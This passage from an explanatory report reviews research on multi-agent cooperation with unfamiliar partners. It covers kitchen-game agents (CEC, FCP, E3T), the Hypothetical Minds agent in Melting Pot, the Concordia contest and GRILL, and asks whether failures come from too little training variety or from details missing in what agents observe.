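Eighty people also played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. CEC scored higher than FCP but lower than E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. People still preferred CEC as a partner. It collided with them least often, and they rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating. Jha and colleagues suggest that getting out of people's way sometimes lowered its score.

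The new kitchens partly resembled the ones CEC was trained on. The program that generated the training kitchens took the walls from the five standard ones and rearranged the pots, ingredients and starting positions. The rules and rewards also stayed the same, so the study doesn't test CEC with new rewards.

A further experiment made the goal ambiguous by letting the agents score on either a pair of green squares or a pair of pink ones, so they had to agree on a colour as well as on who went where. CEC's score on the fixed layout dropped from 0.931 to 0.404, and on new layouts from 0.966 to 0.446. The population-trained agents scored 0.251 on their own layout and almost nothing on new ones.

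### Partners the agent has never met

Melting Pot is a collection of multi-player games for testing learned agents. Agents train on a game, then play it with or against bots whose strategies they have not seen. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) used 30 of these tests across four game environments.

Hypothetical Minds introduces an agent of the same name that uses a language model to guess each player's strategy. The agent writes down several hypotheses and predicts the player's next action under each. A correct prediction moves that hypothesis's score 30% of the way towards 1, and a wrong one moves it 30% of the way towards −1. The agent relies on a hypothesis while its score is at least 0.7. A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to reach that level, with its score rising to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. One wrong prediction then drops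 it to 0.23, and the agent starts looking for alternatives again.

The inferred strategy guides a high-level plan, which the language model breaks into subgoals. Ordinary path-finding code turns the subgoals into moves. PlanReAct, one of the comparison agents, uses the same components but doesn't generate and test hypotheses. The table shows average scores in a cooking game where each player is closer to some of the equipment and the pair does best by dividing the work.

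| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | Reinforcement learning (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 628 | 403 | 244 |
| Semi-skilled | 499 | 456 | 86 |
| Unhelpful | 427 | 293 | 0 |

An unhelpful partner makes a high score harder for any agent to reach, but 427 points were still possible. PPO, which had trained only with copies of itself, saw its score fall from 244 to zero. It had learned to do one part of the job and rely on its partner for the rest. Hypothetical Minds lost about a third of its score. These averages come from only five episodes each, so the difference between 499 and 456 could easily be due to chance.

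A hierarchy alone didn't solve the problem. OPRE, a learning agent whose high level chooses options in response to other players, scored no more than 62 with any of the three partners. But it had the highest scores overall in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players collect resources that stand for cooperating or defecting. OPRE scored 102.5 to Hypothetical Minds' 78.7 with a partner who always cooperated, though Hypothetical Minds did better with a tit-for-tat partner, scoring 52.5 to OPRE's 37.4. Cross and colleagues think OPRE may have collected resources more efficiently, because Hypothetical Minds often crossed the map for something available nearby. Hypothetical Minds often modeled its partner well but was worse at choosing where to go.

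Hypothetical Minds didn't have to learn the games from scratch because the researchers put the rules in its instructions, but they didn't tell it which strategies it would face.

The Concordia contest tested how well language-model agents could find mutual gains with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar situations. Its scenarios were in ordinary language and included negotiations and problems that need collective action. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that the agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, particularly when they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

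Hypothetical Minds ran mainly on GPT-4, and the contest took place in 2024, so neither result reflects the best agents of late 2026. The coding agents set records with independently built partners in November 2026, so newer agents can work well with some strangers. It's less clear how they respond when the payoffs change, because partners in those cooperative games want the same result.

### Partners who want something else

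*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* tests whether an agent stops trying to cooperate when its partner has no reason to. In one of its games, two agents get rewards by meeting at a corner of a grid, but a corner may be worth 1 to one agent and nothing to the other. A square in the centre gives a reward of 0.2 to an agent that goes there without its partner. An agent that reaches any of these squares can't move again.

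Travel time aside, an agent should go to a corner if the chance that its partner will join it is above 20%, because the corner gives a reward of 1 if both go there and the centre gives a certain reward of 0.2. If the agents have no goals in common, that chance is zero, so the agent should go to the centre.

The GRILL agent first learns how to pursue each goal by imitating recordings of other agents, then uses reinforcement learning to learn which goal to pursue. The movements needed to reach a corner are the same for everyone, but the choice of corner depends on what both agents want. When a new partner has different goals, GRILL can therefore keep its low-level policy and choose a different goal.

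The study reports results by how much the agents' goals overlapped, not by whether the agent had seen that combination in training. It therefore shows how well an agent adjusts to different partners, but doesn't measure a drop in performance on held-out cases. In the corner game, all the methods did about as well as a player with full information when the agents shared some or all of their goals. With no shared goals, they all did much worse. An ordinary PPO agent chose the correct square less than 30% of the time and usually went to a corner where nobody would join it.

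In a harder fruit-collecting game, GRILL pursued a worthwhile goal more than 90% of the time, regardless of the overlap. Its remaining mistakes were mostly the opposite kind, settling for fruit it could collect alone when its partner would have helped with something better.

### Too little variety, or a missing detail

Agents might fail in new scenarios because they have practised in too few, in which case more practice helps. They might also fail because their description of the situation leaves out something that matters in the new scenario. Somebody then has to change what they observe, remember or can express.

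The kitchen experiments are the best evidence that too little variety in training causes these failures. CEC and FCP used the same kind of network and the same amount of training, and FCP trained with more partners, yet FCP scored zero on new layouts. Jha and colleagues conclude that agents trained in one kitchen learn sequences such as "move to the third cell from the left" instead of the structure of the task. This explanation also fits BISON's low-level errors in unfamiliar situations and PPO's failure with an unhelpful partner after training only with copies of itself.

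More variety doesn't always help when the amount of training is fixed. When Jha and colleagues combined varied kitchens with a partner that sometimes moved at random, the score on the five standard kitchens dropped from 130.5 to 28.2. They think this combination needs larger networks and longer training.

The clearest evidence for a missing detail comes from the forest domain, where the notation couldn't express distance and all four language models scored zero. More training problems would not have changed that. The fruit game, in which each agent displays a signal that indicates its goals, provides a different kind of evidence. A version of GRILL that also learned to predict its partner's actions earned only 5.5% more than the basic version when the signal was clear, but 95% more when it was very noisy and 143% more with no signal. Both versions trained for the same time with the same range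 of partners, so the difference came from how well they worked out what the partner wanted.

Memory can also supply a missing detail. With the same varied training, CEC agents with memory learned to play the game with green squares almost perfectly, while agents without memory never earned a positive score. Without memory, an agent can't use its partner's earlier moves to work out what the partner is doing.

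Practice can't replace the missing detail. In the corner game, suppose that half of all partners want to meet at the agent's corner. An agent that can tell which partners do goes to the corner with those and to the centre with the rest, and earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 on average. An agent that can't tell has to treat all partners alike. Its best choice is always to go to the corner, which earns 0.5 on average, however many partners it has practised with.

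In the game with green and pink squares, CEC scored less than half as much as in the simpler game, even though it had practised on a wide range of layouts. It may have needed more training, or it may have had no good way to tell which colour its partner had chosen.

A designer can test for a missing detail by collecting situations that the agent describes in the same way and asking what it should have done in each. If the right actions differ, the description needs another feature. If the description already distinguishes the situations but the agent still chooses badly in unfamiliar ones, it probably needs more varied practice. For the robots on the pads, the description "Yellow is nearby" leaves out whether Yellow still wants the points. Blue should go to a pad if Yellow does and save its moves if Yellow doesn't, so its description needs to include what Yellow wants.
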